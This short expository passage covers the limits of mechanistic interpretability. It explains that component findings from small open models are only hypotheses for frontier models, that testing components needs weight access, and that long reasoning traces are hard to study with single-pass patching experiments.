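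If a component causes a failure in a small open model, the claim that it does the same in a frontier model is best treated as a hypothesis. Outsiders can test some of the hypothesis's predictions by changing prompts, but only someone with access to the weights can test the component itself. Reasoning models are harder to study because an error may develop over thousands of written tokens, while most patching experiments examine a single forward pass. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists better methods and a unified theory among the field's unmet needs.
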